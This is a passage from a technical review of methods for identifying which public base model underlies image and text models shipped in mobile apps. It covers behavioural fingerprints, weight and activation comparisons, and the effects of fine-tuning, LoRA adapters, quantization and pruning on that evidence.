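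Fine-tuning also makes the method less accurate, because the app model's features no longer quite match the candidate's. Accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues retrained more blocks. The effect was worse for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, where the right candidate stood out much less clearly from the others. All three networks contain batch-normalization layers, and Chen and colleagues suggest that updates to the stored statistics shift the features even where the weights have changed only a little.

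This is a problem for identifying app models, since MobileNet is so common in them. Other training settings matter too, besides the number of retrained blocks. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for up to three blocks and 0.00001 for four or five, and they think the lower rate may explain why accuracy sometimes rose again. A developer who followed the Keras guide, with its low learning rate and fixed normalization statistics, would probably leave a clearer fingerprint than one who retrained a few blocks at the higher rate.

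#### False matches

Two pictures can get the same label even if the app model turns them into completely different features. This happens most often when there are few classes. Chen and colleagues tried pairs made for VGG19 on classifiers that really came from VGG16:

| Task of the classifier | Classes | Matching proportion for the wrong candidate, three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling dogs from cats | 2 | 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86 |
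| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 100 | 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08 |

Two of the three dog-and-cat values are above the threshold of 0.75. The right candidate still scored higher, but an investigator who didn't have it could have accepted VGG19.

The number of classes is only part of the problem. One classifier for the ten handwritten digits was fine-tuned from VGG19, yet it matched on 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet. When probes and synthetic pictures look nothing like digits, such a model may give most of them the same label. In the extreme case, a model that always outputs "1" would match on every pair for every candidate.

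To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues ignore the label that occurs most often among the matching pairs. They call the remaining matches the supporting set and accept the candidate only if this set is large enough. Suppose 86 of 100 pairs match, but 82 of them match on the label "3". The supporting set then has only four pairs, so the investigator should try more pairs before accepting the candidate.

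Chen and colleagues require at least seven supporting pairs, a minimum they calculate by considering a model that assigns labels at random. Only one label can have a probability above 1/2, so every other label has a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of matching on K particular pairs, all with these other labels, is therefore at most (1/2)^K. For K = 7 this is about 0.008, below the chosen limit of 0.01.

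In the experiments, every answer that passed this check was correct. With photos as probes, 97 of the 126 answers passed after 20 pairs and all 126 after 100. With noise as probes, only 41 passed after 100 pairs. Without the check, 65% of the answers from noise probes were correct.

The calculation has a gap, however. It gives the probability of matching on seven particular pairs, not of finding seven or more matches somewhere among all the pairs. Suppose a two-class model labels each picture by tossing a coin. Out of 100 pairs, about 50 will match, roughly half of them on each label. The supporting set will then have around 20 pairs, far more than seven, so the model will pass as non-random even though its labels are pure chance. (The separate threshold of 0.75 would still reject the candidate in this case.)

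An investigator could get a fairer comparison by shuffling the pairs, so that each probe is matched with a synthetic picture made from a different probe. If the real pairs agree 80% of the time and the shuffled pairs 78% of the time, the high agreement is almost no evidence about the backbone. If the shuffled pairs agree only 15% of the time, neither luck nor a label the model gives too often can explain the 80%. Shuffling takes no extra queries, since the investigator already has a label for every picture.

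The investigator also needs to run the same pairs on reference models, because shuffling doesn't rule out an unrelated backbone that happens to extract some of the same features.

#### Using the full scores

Chen and colleagues use only the top label because they assume that a service may hide the rest. An investigator with the file can compare all the scores for the probe and the synthetic picture, which should reduce false matches. For example, a dog-and-cat classifier might label both pictures "dog" but with scores of 0.99 and 0.55, which are too far apart for two pictures with supposedly identical features. Chen and colleagues didn't test this version of their method.

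They compare their label-only method with a 2018 method by Bolun Wang and colleagues, which relies on full scores. The 2018 method looks for pictures that make nearly all of the candidate's features zero. A simple head multiplies the features by its weights and adds a constant for each class, so only the constants remain when the features are zero. If the app model has the candidate's backbone, different pictures of this kind should therefore give almost the same scores. In tests on 42 classifiers with frozen backbones, the label-only method became competitive with the 2018 method once it had more than about ten queries.

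### Newer methods for vision models

#### Choosing the expected pattern in advance

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, show that whoever picks the pictures can manipulate a ModelDiff comparison. They altered pictures to make them unusually easy to classify, so that unrelated networks all gave the correct answer with high confidence and therefore responded alike. For classifiers of dog breeds, the average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for models that shared a source. A model's owner could supply such pictures as evidence against a competitor, so an auditor should design new pictures instead of accepting those of an interested party.

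Shao and colleagues also propose a version called FIT-ModelDiff, which fixes the expected pattern in advance. The investigator chooses a sequence of 256 bits, each +1 or −1, and perturbs 256 pictures so that the candidate's reactions match it. The cosine between the outputs for the ordinary and the perturbed picture should be at least 0.924 for a bit of +1 and lower for a bit of −1. To help preserve the pattern after retraining, the investigator also uses several fine-tuned, pruned or retrained copies of the candidate when designing the perturbations.

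The investigator then reads the 256 bits from the app model and counts the errors. If an unrelated model's bits are like coin tosses, about 128 of them will be wrong. Shao and colleagues accept a model as a descendant only if at most 31.6% of the bits, or 80, are wrong. The chance of so few errors in 256 coin tosses is about one in a billion. This figure applies to real networks only to the extent that their bits behave like coin tosses. In their tests, more than half of the bits from unrelated models were wrong on average, so the assumption didn't make the limit too lenient there.

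Shao and colleagues tested both methods on MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 classifiers. ModelDiff and FIT-ModelDiff each recognised all 12 models made by transfer learning (retraining for a new task). ModelDiff wrongly accepted 4.0% of the unrelated models in 144 comparisons, while FIT-ModelDiff accepted none. FIT-ModelDiff also produced readable patterns on three newer architectures, ViT, Swin Transformer and EfficientNet.

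The extra preparation is practical for a short list of candidates. For MobileNetV2, each round of adjusting the pictures took 4.3 seconds on the researchers' graphics cards, so the full 300 rounds would take a little over 20 minutes. The investigator also has to retrain a few copies of the candidate. For an audit, it makes sense to record the bit sequence and the finished pictures before running the app model, so that nobody can claim the investigator adapted them to get a match.

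FIT-ModelDiff needs full scores to recognise a model with new classes. Shao and colleagues call detecting such models from top labels alone an open problem, although Chen and colleagues had reported doing it four years earlier. The difference in tasks helps reconcile the two positions. Chen and colleagues mostly chose among known candidates, and their best results were for frozen backbones. Deciding from labels alone whether one particular candidate is the base of a heavily retrained model is much harder.

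#### From a classifier to a detector

Developers also use a classifier's backbone to build models that locate or outline objects. These models output a list of boxes or a map of labelled pixels, so methods that compare class scores no longer apply. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces every output to the classes it contains. Boxes around two dogs and a car become "dog, car", as does a pixel map with areas labelled "dog" and "car".

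UniReFP uses ten groups of ten perturbed pictures. Geng and colleagues design each group so that the protected model finds the same classes in all ten pictures and produces similar features. They also run the pictures through separately trained classifiers and favour perturbations that make those classifiers disagree within the group. To test another model, they measure how well its class lists agree within each group. Scores range from 0 for two lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. For example, "dog, car" and "dog" score about 0.69. A high average over all the groups suggests that the model has the protected backbone.

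Geng and colleagues tested 18 cases in which the task changed between classification, detection and pixel labelling, using three image datasets. In each case they compared 50 models built on the protected backbone with 50 independent ones. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen descendant scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. It was above 0.8 in every case and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. It was close to 1 when the protected model was a classifier, which is the most likely starting point for an app developer.

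The main limitation is that both models have to recognise the same classes. Geng and colleagues don't expect UniReFP to work if someone turns a model for animals into one for vehicles, and many app developers make this kind of change. The same caution applies to the near-perfect scores they report for UniReFP and LiteGuard after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning in those tests meant more training on the original task with the original classes.

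Matched features might work better for a detector with new classes. If two pictures produce the same features at every point where the detector reads from its backbone, it should draw the same boxes for both, whatever labels it gives the objects. The investigator would also have to match the positions of the features, and often match features in several layers at once. Chen and colleagues tested only classifiers, so this idea still needs to be tried on detectors.

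#### Comparing the features themselves

If the investigator can read the app model's intermediate results, they can compare its features with a candidate's without using the head. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) does this for a range of vision backbones. It uses a calibrated form of centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure that did poorly at finding parents in Yu and Wang's tests. The scores separated models of the same family from unrelated ones with an AUC of 0.92, but the paper presents the method as a way to identify a model's general kind, not its exact parent. The method could help shorten a list of candidates when the architecture is hidden, but it would not distinguish between two publishers' MobileNetV2 checkpoints.

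## Text models: BERT variants and small language models in apps

Text models contain evidence of their origin that image models lack, namely a vocabulary and an embedding table. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one its number in the fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up that number in its embedding table, which has one row of learned numbers for each token. The rows only work with the vocabulary they were learned with, so a developer who fine-tunes a public text model nearly always keeps both.

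Other evidence is harder to get. The slightly altered pictures used to test image models have no direct equivalent in text, because an investigator can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can a pixel. Many text models also generate free text instead of scores for a few classes, which makes their outputs harder to compare.

### Text models in apps since 2021

None of the 43 structural matches that Huang and colleagues found in 2021 was a text model. Running a public text model on a phone has since become much easier. Google's LiteRT-LM, a runtime for language models, accepts ready-converted files from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes adding such models to Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game, over five days in April 2026. The production version offers Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6 GB file for phones with at least 8 GB of memory, and Qwen3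 0.6B, a 614 MB file for phones with at least 2 GB.

Oliveira adapted the models' behaviour mainly through the prompt, which went through four complete rewrites. If a developer leaves the weights unchanged in this way, a file hash is enough to identify the model. But the investigator has to find the file first, and an app may download a model of this size separately instead of including it in the app package. Oliveira also considered AICore, an Android service that lets apps use Google's Gemini Nano. The operating system manages that model, so an app that relies on AICore has no model file of its own.

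The case also shows why model names in an app's code are weak evidence. Seven models appeared in Palabrita's code during the five days, but Oliveira ran only three of them and shipped two. Qwen3 0.6B replaced Gemma 3 1B after less than eight hours.

One game can't show how common this is. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) surveys 149 Android apps on GitHub that have at least one large language model (LLM) component. The survey doesn't update the 2021 count of models that apps run on the phone, because an LLM component may only call a remote service and open-source projects on GitHub are not a sample of Google Play apps.

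### What the vocabulary and layer shapes reveal

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the usual starting point for apps that classify text or find answers in it. Its smaller relatives have different shapes, as their published configurations show:

| Clue | BERT-base | DistilBERT | MobileBERT | ALBERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 30,522 | 30,522 | 30,522 | 30,000 |
| Numbers per token in the embedding table | 768 | 768 | 128 | 128 |
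| Hidden width (features per token between layers) | 768 | 768 | 512 | 768 |
| Layers | 12 | 6 | 24 | 12, all with the same weights |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 12 | 4 | 12 |

The BERT-base, DistilBERT and MobileBERT figures are for the "uncased" versions, which ignore capital letters.

The shape of the embedding table is enough to distinguish most of these models. A table of 30,000 × 128 suggests ALBERT, and one of 30,522 × 128 suggests MobileBERT. A table of 30,522 × 768 fits both BERT-base and DistilBERT, but BERT-base has twice as many layers. ALBERT is also distinctive because its 12 layers share one set of weights, which a converted file may store once or as 12 identical copies.

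The number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another, is harder to read from the file. In BERT-base, the weight matrix that prepares the comparison is 768 × 768 regardless of the number of heads. The investigator has to look at the operation that splits the 768 features into one group per head, which produces 12 groups of 64.

Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, suggest using the maximum text length a model accepts as another clue. Their example is RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, whose fine-tuned versions often keep its 512-token limit. All four models in the table have this limit, so it doesn't distinguish them, but it can help rule out a candidate with a different limit.

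The investigator should compare the vocabulary entry by entry as well as by size. If two vocabularies have the same number of tokens but list different ones, the models probably come from different training runs. A shorter list is less conclusive, because the developer may have removed tokens for languages the app doesn't need. In that case, the remaining tokens will usually still be in the original order. The version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters has its own vocabulary of 28,996 tokens.

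These clues can't distinguish checkpoints with the same configuration and vocabulary. Google has published another 25 BERT-base models, the MultiBERTs, trained from different random starting points. They have the same vocabulary and layer shapes as the original uncased BERT-base, as do its many fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face. The investigator needs the weights to tell these models apart, and can use the MultiBERTs as reference models.

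### Embedding rows that training never touches

Even full fine-tuning can leave part of a BERT model's embedding table unchanged. During training, the model looks up only the rows for tokens in the developer's texts. The other rows don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero.

Suppose the developer's texts contain 8,000 of BERT's 30,522 tokens. The embedding table's rows for the other 22,522 tokens, which hold about 17.3 million numbers, should still match the base model exactly if the app stores the weights at full precision. A test that counts identical layers would report the whole table as changed, so the investigator should compare it row by row. BERT's uncased vocabulary has nearly a thousand placeholder entries that ordinary text never uses, and their rows are a good place to start.

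Two common practices complicate comparing unused embedding rows with those in the original model. Some training programs use weight decay, which slightly shrinks all weights at each step. This scales an unused row but leaves its cosine similarity to the original at 1. Many generative models also use the embedding table to score the next token, so every row affects the output and can change at every step. This makes the comparison less useful for generative models than for BERT classifiers.

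Distillation doesn't normally copy weights, but DistilBERT's training started from a copy of every other layer of BERT. If a six-layer app model looks somewhat similar to BERT-base, the investigator should therefore compare it with DistilBERT before treating BERT-base as the immediate parent.

### What a low-rank adapter does to the weights

Fine-tuning every weight of a language model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze a weight matrix W and train two much smaller matrices, B and A. Merging the adapter gives

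W′ = W + s × B × A,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 1,024 × 1,024 and the adapter has rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The developer trains 16,384 numbers, or about 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in W.

After merging, however, nearly every number in W may have changed. For example, let s be 1, B be a column with the entries 0.1 and 0.2, and A be the row (1, −1):

| | First row | Second row |
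|---|---|---|
| Base model | (1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Change from the adapter | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| App model | (1.1, 1.9) | (3.2, 3.8) |

All four weights are different, so a test for identical layers fails. But the second row of the change is exactly twice the first, so the change has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Similarly, a rank-8 adapter can only add combinations of eight rows, however large the matrix is.

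To test for a low-rank adapter, the investigator can subtract the candidate's matrix from the app model's and compute the singular values of the result, which measure the size of the difference in each independent direction. With the right base and a rank-8 adapter, at most eight singular values are clearly above zero, and rounding keeps the others from being exactly zero. An unrelated candidate leaves large values in most of the 1,024 directions. A low-rank difference is strong evidence that the models are related, and it also shows how the developer retrained the base.

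The difference between an app's model and a sibling can also be low-rank. If two developers each merge a rank-8 adapter into the same base, their models differ by a matrix of rank at most 16. The investigator should compare the ranks for several candidates before deciding which is the parent.

Developers often add adapters to only some of the matrices. The other matrices, usually including the embedding table, stay identical to the base model's, so they can still be matched exactly. If the app stores the adapter separately and adds it at run time, all the base weights are unchanged.

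### Fingerprints from weights and activations

The permutation test of Zhu and colleagues compares the weights of language models directly. HuRef, an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues, relies on the directions of a model's weight vectors staying stable after pretraining, according to *ImF* (2025). *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes HuRef's fingerprint as an algebraic combination of attention weights.

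Such combinations can remain the same when the individual weights change. Attention compares tokens through two matrices, Q and K, whose combined effect depends on the product Q × Kᵀ (the ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places). If someone multiplies both matrices by the same rotation R, the new product is

(Q × R) × (K × R)ᵀ = Q × R × Rᵀ × Kᵀ = Q × Kᵀ,

because a rotation times its transpose cancels out. An investigator who compares Q alone could miss the relationship, while comparing the products would reveal it.

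#### Comparing activations with REEF

Another approach is to compare the features that two models compute from the same text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, give both models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common false answers. For each model, they calculate how similar its features are for every pair of questions. This gives a table of 200 × 200 numbers. After centring the two tables, K and L, they calculate

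similarity = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the dot product of the two tables. This is centered kernel alignment, the measure already used on image models, and it amounts to a cosine between the tables. The tables have the same size even if one model is wider than the other, and reordering the features doesn't change them.

In the original test, models derived from Meta's Llama-2-7B, including a 4-bit version, scored 0.9585 against it on average, while unrelated models scored 0.2361. Features from layer 18 alone separated the groups just as clearly, with scores of 0.9973 and 0.2223.

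Newer models are harder to separate. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) repeats the test on 14 models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version from each of seven families. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.718, and every pair scored above 0.5. One explanation in the paper is that separately trained models learn to represent text similarly. The score is also biased upward when there are only 200 questions and thousands of features, but the original test used the uncorrected score too, so this bias alone doesn't explain the difference.

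*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports better results from using REEF to rank candidates. Among 34 models, REEF ranked the right base first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. However, Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored only 0.816. The features were prepared differently in the two tests, so 0.816 and 0.718 aren't directly comparable, but a threshold chosen from the Llama-2 results would clearly be unsafe. REEF is more useful for making a shortlist than for confirming a match.

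Similar training data can also mislead these methods. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) continued training two unrelated base models on the same new texts, then tested whether fingerprints could tell the true descendant of one base from the descendant of the other. Existing methods largely tracked how close the new texts were to the original training data. They did worse when the new data was computer code, which differed sharply from the original web text. The paper presents its own fingerprint as the solution, but the experiment is still a good reason to use reference models trained on similar data.

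### Early attempts to identify a model from its text

*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest, held before these methods existed, in which 13 teams tried to match 12 fine-tuned language models to 11 public candidates using only the models' output. One candidate had no fine-tuned version in the set, and one fine-tuned model came from none of the candidates.

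The best team identified seven of the 12 models with 1,212 queries, and the runner-up identified six with 168. Both worked by hand, using clues in the public descriptions of the candidates. They asked about the current president or COVID-19 to estimate the date of the training data, and tried different languages. Some contestants also noticed that two models took longer to load and guessed that they were the largest. The organisers' automatic method, which compared the first characters of the models' answers, also identified six but generated 500,000 texts.

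Nine teams recognised a model that wrote computer code, because its base also wrote code. No team identified the GPT-2 model retrained on medical papers, although four recognised another descendant of GPT-2. Only one team correctly said that one model's base wasn't on the list. The teams often chose the most plausible candidate, and Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledge that such clues can't establish a match when the other candidates can't be ruled out.

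Foley and colleagues automated the process for ten bases and ten fine-tuned models, one from each base. They trained a classifier to recognise each base's answers, using a BERT model to encode the text. They ran every classifier on a fine-tuned model's answers to many prompts and attributed the model to the base with the most votes. The best version identified the correct base for eight of the ten models, compared with five for simply counting identical answers.

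This was a good result from text alone, but the bases differed in vocabulary, size or design, so someone with the files could have told them apart without running them. The test didn't include the harder case of choosing between checkpoints with the same vocabulary and shape. Several bases were small enough for a phone, including GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters.

### Recent tests that use only outputs

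Three newer tests compare an app model with one particular base. They are for models that generate text, so they don't directly apply to a BERT classifier. They also differ in what the investigator needs:

| Test | Needed from the base | Needed from the app model | Smallest base model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted prompts | full access, including gradients | generated text, or token probabilities for a faster test | 135 million parameters |
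| Order of training data | the training examples and their order | probabilities of given texts, or estimates from generated tokens | about 1 billion |
| Multiple-choice answers (Stemma) | scores for the next token | generated text | 1.7 billion |

An investigator with a working language-model file can usually get all the outputs these tests need from the app model. The requirements for the base model are stricter.

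#### Crafted prompts

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, present LLMPrint, which asks a model to choose between two words. Each prompt starts with an instruction to output a random word, followed by a series of tokens that the program adjusts until the base slightly prefers one word of a chosen pair. If z₁ and z₂ are the base's scores for the two words, the program tries to make this quantity small:

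−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α × |z₁ − z₂|.

The function σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a preference for the first word, and the second keeps that preference weak, because a weak preference is more likely than a strong one to be specific to this base model. Another term keeps all other words less likely than these two, so that small changes to the model don't make one of the others the most likely.

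The investigator records the base model's preference on each of about 300 prompts and counts how many the app model shares. The investigator then sets a threshold based on how often unrelated models agree with the base. If they agree on 55% of the prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a threshold four standard deviations above the average would be 67%.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 retrained and 230 quantized versions of five base models. The smallest base model, SmolLM2-135M, would easily fit on a phone. Using text alone, LLMPrint recognised 86.7% of SmolLM2-135M's retrained versions and 90% of its quantized ones, with no false matches. With token probabilities, it recognised 96.7% of the retrained versions. The missed models had often lost much of their general ability during retraining.

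Related models could have looked alike only because they shared a tokenizer. To check this, the researchers repeated the test for Llama and Mistral using only words that were single tokens in both vocabularies, and the results remained strong.

Making 300 prompts for a base model with 8 billion parameters took about 60 hours on one graphics card. Checking a suspect model took 14 seconds with probabilities but 28 minutes without them, because the text-only test generated 100 answers to each prompt.

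#### The order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models tend to memorize later training examples better than earlier ones. The investigator measures the probability the app model assigns to each of the base model's training examples, then checks whether examples from later in training have higher probabilities. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, because the base model's publisher shuffled the examples at random.

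Some texts are easier to predict than others, whatever their position. The investigator can allow for this by dividing each probability by the one from an unrelated reference model:

adjusted score = log(app model's probability / reference model's probability).

The test ranks the examples by this score and correlates the ranks with the training order. The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo models, two families with public training data.

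The tests covered more than 40 models fine-tuned from checkpoints with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million. Four of the 29 Pythia models gave weaker results, and all four had 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest Pythia size tested. Three of those four had also become much worse at predicting the original training data.

The same test exposed a probable mistake in the documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped. The publisher lists the model as trained on data without duplicates, but the model's probabilities followed the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. An investigator who trusted the documentation could have compared the model with the wrong training order.

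Outsiders can't run the test on most phone models. Google and Alibaba could run it on Gemma and Qwen, but they haven't released the ordered training data that an outsider would need. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a publisher could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

#### Unusual wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions to which the base model gives a consistent wrong answer. Correct answers are weak evidence of origin because many models give them. Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and keeps 40 for which the base model strongly favors an unusual wrong answer. It also checks that an unrelated model rarely makes the same choice.

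Some models tend to choose "A" regardless of the question, so Stemma rearranges the options to put each answer under every letter. With 40 four-option questions, the app model answers 160 times, and the score is the proportion of answers that match the base's. In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its base on 39 of 40 questions. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, as expected from guessing among four options. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so careful selection separated the related model from the unrelated one much more clearly.

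Stemma's main test used 56 public checkpoints from seven groups. The checkpoints had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and included fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models. The test compared 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs.

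The same researchers measured an AUC of 0.516 for LLMPrint on their models, barely better than chance, whereas Hu and colleagues, who created it, had reported at least 0.943 in the text-only setting. One likely reason is that the Stemma benchmark often made the fingerprint with plain text but queried the suspect model through a chat template, which adds its own instructions and markers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUC reached only 0.615 when the base was also a chat model. Each team tested its own method against competitors, so an independent comparison would be valuable. An investigator who has the model file can at least avoid the mismatch by giving both models exactly the same text.

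Stemma may work less well on the smallest phone models. It needs a model that can answer multiple-choice questions reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that weaker models may not suit the method. The smallest model they tested was almost three times the size of Palabrita's Qwen3 0.6B.

The Stemma benchmark also counts any two models from the same group as related, including siblings. A high score can therefore show that an app model belongs to the Qwen2.5-7B group without showing whether the developer started from the base or the instruction-tuned version. If the weights are readable, comparing them with those of both versions is a better way to find out.

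## How quantization, pruning and distillation affect identification

After a developer shrinks a model to fit a phone, none of its layers may exactly match those of the base model it came from. How much other evidence remains depends on the method. Quantization only rounds the weights, pruning removes some of them, and distillation replaces the whole network with a newly trained one.

### Quantization

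For weights, the formula for recovering a number from its stored integer simplifies to

weight = scale × integer.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* sets the zero point to 0 for weights, so it has no effect on them. The weights are integers from −127 to 127. Intermediate results can have a different zero point.

Increasing the integer by one changes the weight by the scale, so rounding moves a weight by at most half the scale. This holds only if the scale is large enough for the biggest weight to fit. A converter can also choose a smaller scale and clip the few weights that no longer fit, which can move those weights much further.

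The largest of the four weights in the earlier comparison (0.40, −0.12, 0.05, 0.31) is 0.40, so the 8-bit scale is 0.40/127, or about 0.00315. A 4-bit format with integers from −7 to 7 needs a scale of 0.40/7, or about 0.0571, which is 18 times as coarse.

| | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored integers | 127, −38, 16, 98 | 7, −2, 1, 5 |
| Recovered weights | 0.400, −0.120, 0.050, 0.309 | 0.400, −0.114, 0.057, 0.286 |
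| Largest error | 0.0013 | 0.024 |
| Cosine with the original | above 0.9999 | about 0.999 |
| Relative distance | 0.3% | 5.0% |

A test for identical layers fails in both cases because rounding changes nearly all the weights. The direction of the weight vector changes little, because the rounding errors are small compared with the larger weights, which dominate the cosine. The errors are also positive or negative without a pattern, so they don't turn the vector consistently one way.

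#### Rounding the candidate as well

The investigator can restore an exact test by quantizing the candidate the same way and comparing the integers. If the developer froze the backbone and used the same settings, the integers should match, except for a few weights that lie almost exactly halfway between two quantization steps.

Some integers in unrelated layers will match by chance. If the weights of two such layers follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 steps at 8 bits, about 1% of their integers will be equal. At 4 bits, about 17% will be equal because there are only 15 possible integers. Both rates are so far below 100% that a few hundred weights are enough to recognise a frozen layer.

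However, 4-bit rounding can hide light retraining. The earlier comparison also had a fine-tuned version of the four weights, (0.41, −0.11, 0.05, 0.30). After rounding, the two versions look like this:

| | 8-bit integers | 4-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 127, −38, 16, 98 | 7, −2, 1, 5 |
| Fine-tuned version | 127, −34, 15, 93 | 7, −2, 1, 5 |

At 8 bits, three of the four integers differ. At 4 bits, all four match, and only the scale has changed, from 0.0571 to 0.0586. An investigator with a 4-bit file may therefore identify the base model but be unable to tell whether the developer froze the backbone or trained it only lightly.

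Some older files store weights as unsigned integers with a zero point such as 128, so the 8-bit values above would appear as 255, 90, 144 and 226. If the investigator does not subtract the zero point, the cosine similarity with the original weights drops to about 0.85.

#### One scale for each channel

Google's specification gives each output channel of a convolution its own scale. If a second channel has weights one-tenth as large (0.04, −0.012, 0.005, 0.031), the first channel's scale would convert them to the integers 13, −4, 2 and 10, which are rather coarse. Its own scale converts them to 127, −38, 16 and 98, the same integers as in the first channel.

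Separate scales also help with folded batch normalization, which multiplies all the weights in a channel by one number. If the scale comes from the channel's largest weight, a positive multiplier changes only the scale, while a negative one also reverses the signs of the integers. For example, multiplying the first channel by 2.4 gives (0.96, −0.288, 0.12, 0.744), and the integers are still 127, −38, 16 and 98. An investigator who finds matching 8-bit integers but different scales has probably found a frozen convolution whose normalization statistics changed. This inference follows from the arithmetic and is worth testing on real files.

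To compare a whole layer at once, the investigator has to multiply each channel by its scale first. Otherwise every channel appears to be about the same size.

Biases need similar care, because their stored values can differ between two files even when the original bias is the same. Google specifies that biases be stored as 32-bit integers, with a scale equal to the layer's input scale times its weight scale. If the weight scale is 0.003 and the input scale is 0.02, a bias of 0.5 is stored as 8,333. If the new app's pictures lead to an input scale of 0.025, the same bias is stored as 6,667.

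#### Training with simulated quantization

A developer can also simulate rounding during training, rather than only rounding the weights afterward. At each step, the network calculates its output with rounded weights, but the training program adjusts a stored, unrounded copy. The network can then learn weights that still work well after rounding.

For identification, quantization-aware training amounts to more fine-tuning. It can move the weights by any number of quantization steps, so rounding the candidate's weights no longer reproduces the app model's integers, even if the developer had originally trained only the head. The cosine similarity usually stays high, as it does after ordinary fine-tuning. A publisher may also have trained an official 8-bit release this way, so the investigator should include that release as a separate candidate rather than rely on a rounded copy of the 32-bit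 release.

#### Structure and behaviour after rounding

Quantization keeps the main layers and their shapes, but it changes the data types, which can make a strict comparison of layer codes fail. It can also add small operators. Some operations, such as joining two branches, require the same scale for all their inputs and outputs, and Google's specification includes a QUANTIZE operator that converts values from one scale to another. The investigator can leave these conversions out when counting layers.

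Quantization usually changes a model's behaviour little, because a developer wouldn't ship an 8-bit model that gives different answers from the original. Small differences are still normal. Google warns that hardware may depart slightly from the specification, so the same file can give slightly different scores on a phone and on the investigator's computer. A behavioural test should therefore look for a similar pattern of scores rather than identical scores.

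### Pruning

In the ModelDiff paper, Li and colleagues distinguish weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero, from channel pruning, which removes whole output channels. After either kind, the developer typically fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. Shao and colleagues use the term "weight pruning" differently, for a method they describe as removing neurons according to their activations.

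#### Zeroed weights

Weight pruning doesn't change the shape of any layer, so the structural comparison still works. If a developer zeroes the two smallest of the four example weights, the result is (0.40, 0, 0, 0.31). The two nonzero weights still match the original exactly, though the layer as a whole no longer does.

The cosine falls by an amount that the investigator can predict. Let a be the original weights and b the pruned ones. Each entry of b is either zero or equal to the entry in a, so a · b equals ‖b‖², and

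cosine = ‖b‖² / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖) = ‖b‖ / ‖a‖.

In the example this is about 0.97. For a large layer whose weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the formula gives these values before any retraining:

| Share of weights removed | Cosine if the smallest go | Cosine if random ones go |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.707 |
| 80% | 0.806 | 0.447 |

Developers normally prune the smallest weights because removing them harms accuracy least. These weights also contribute least to the cosine similarity between a layer and its base, so even a layer that has lost 80% of its weights should remain far more similar to its base than to an unrelated checkpoint.

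The investigator can get a more accurate comparison by using only the weights that pruning left in place. These match the base model exactly until the pruned model is retrained. Retraining changes them, but the usual graded measures of similarity still apply. The investigator should leave out the same positions when comparing the reference models, so that every score uses the same number of weights.

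The positions of the zeros are also evidence of which base model was used. If the developer zeroed the smaller half of a layer's weights, nearly all the zeros should fall on the smaller half of the true base's weights, compared with only about half of them in an unrelated checkpoint. This should still work if the developer later retrained the remaining weights, provided the zeroed weights stayed at zero.

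Rounding can also produce zeros without any pruning. In the bell-curve example used for rounding, about 24% of the weights become zero at 4 bits, and about 1% at 8 bits, because they are smaller than half a step.

#### Removed channels

Channel pruning changes the shapes of the weight tensors, so the investigator has to work out which channels remain before comparing weights. If the candidate's first convolution has 32 channels and the app model's has 24, the investigator can pair each of the 24 with one of the 32 by cosine similarity, as with reordered channels.

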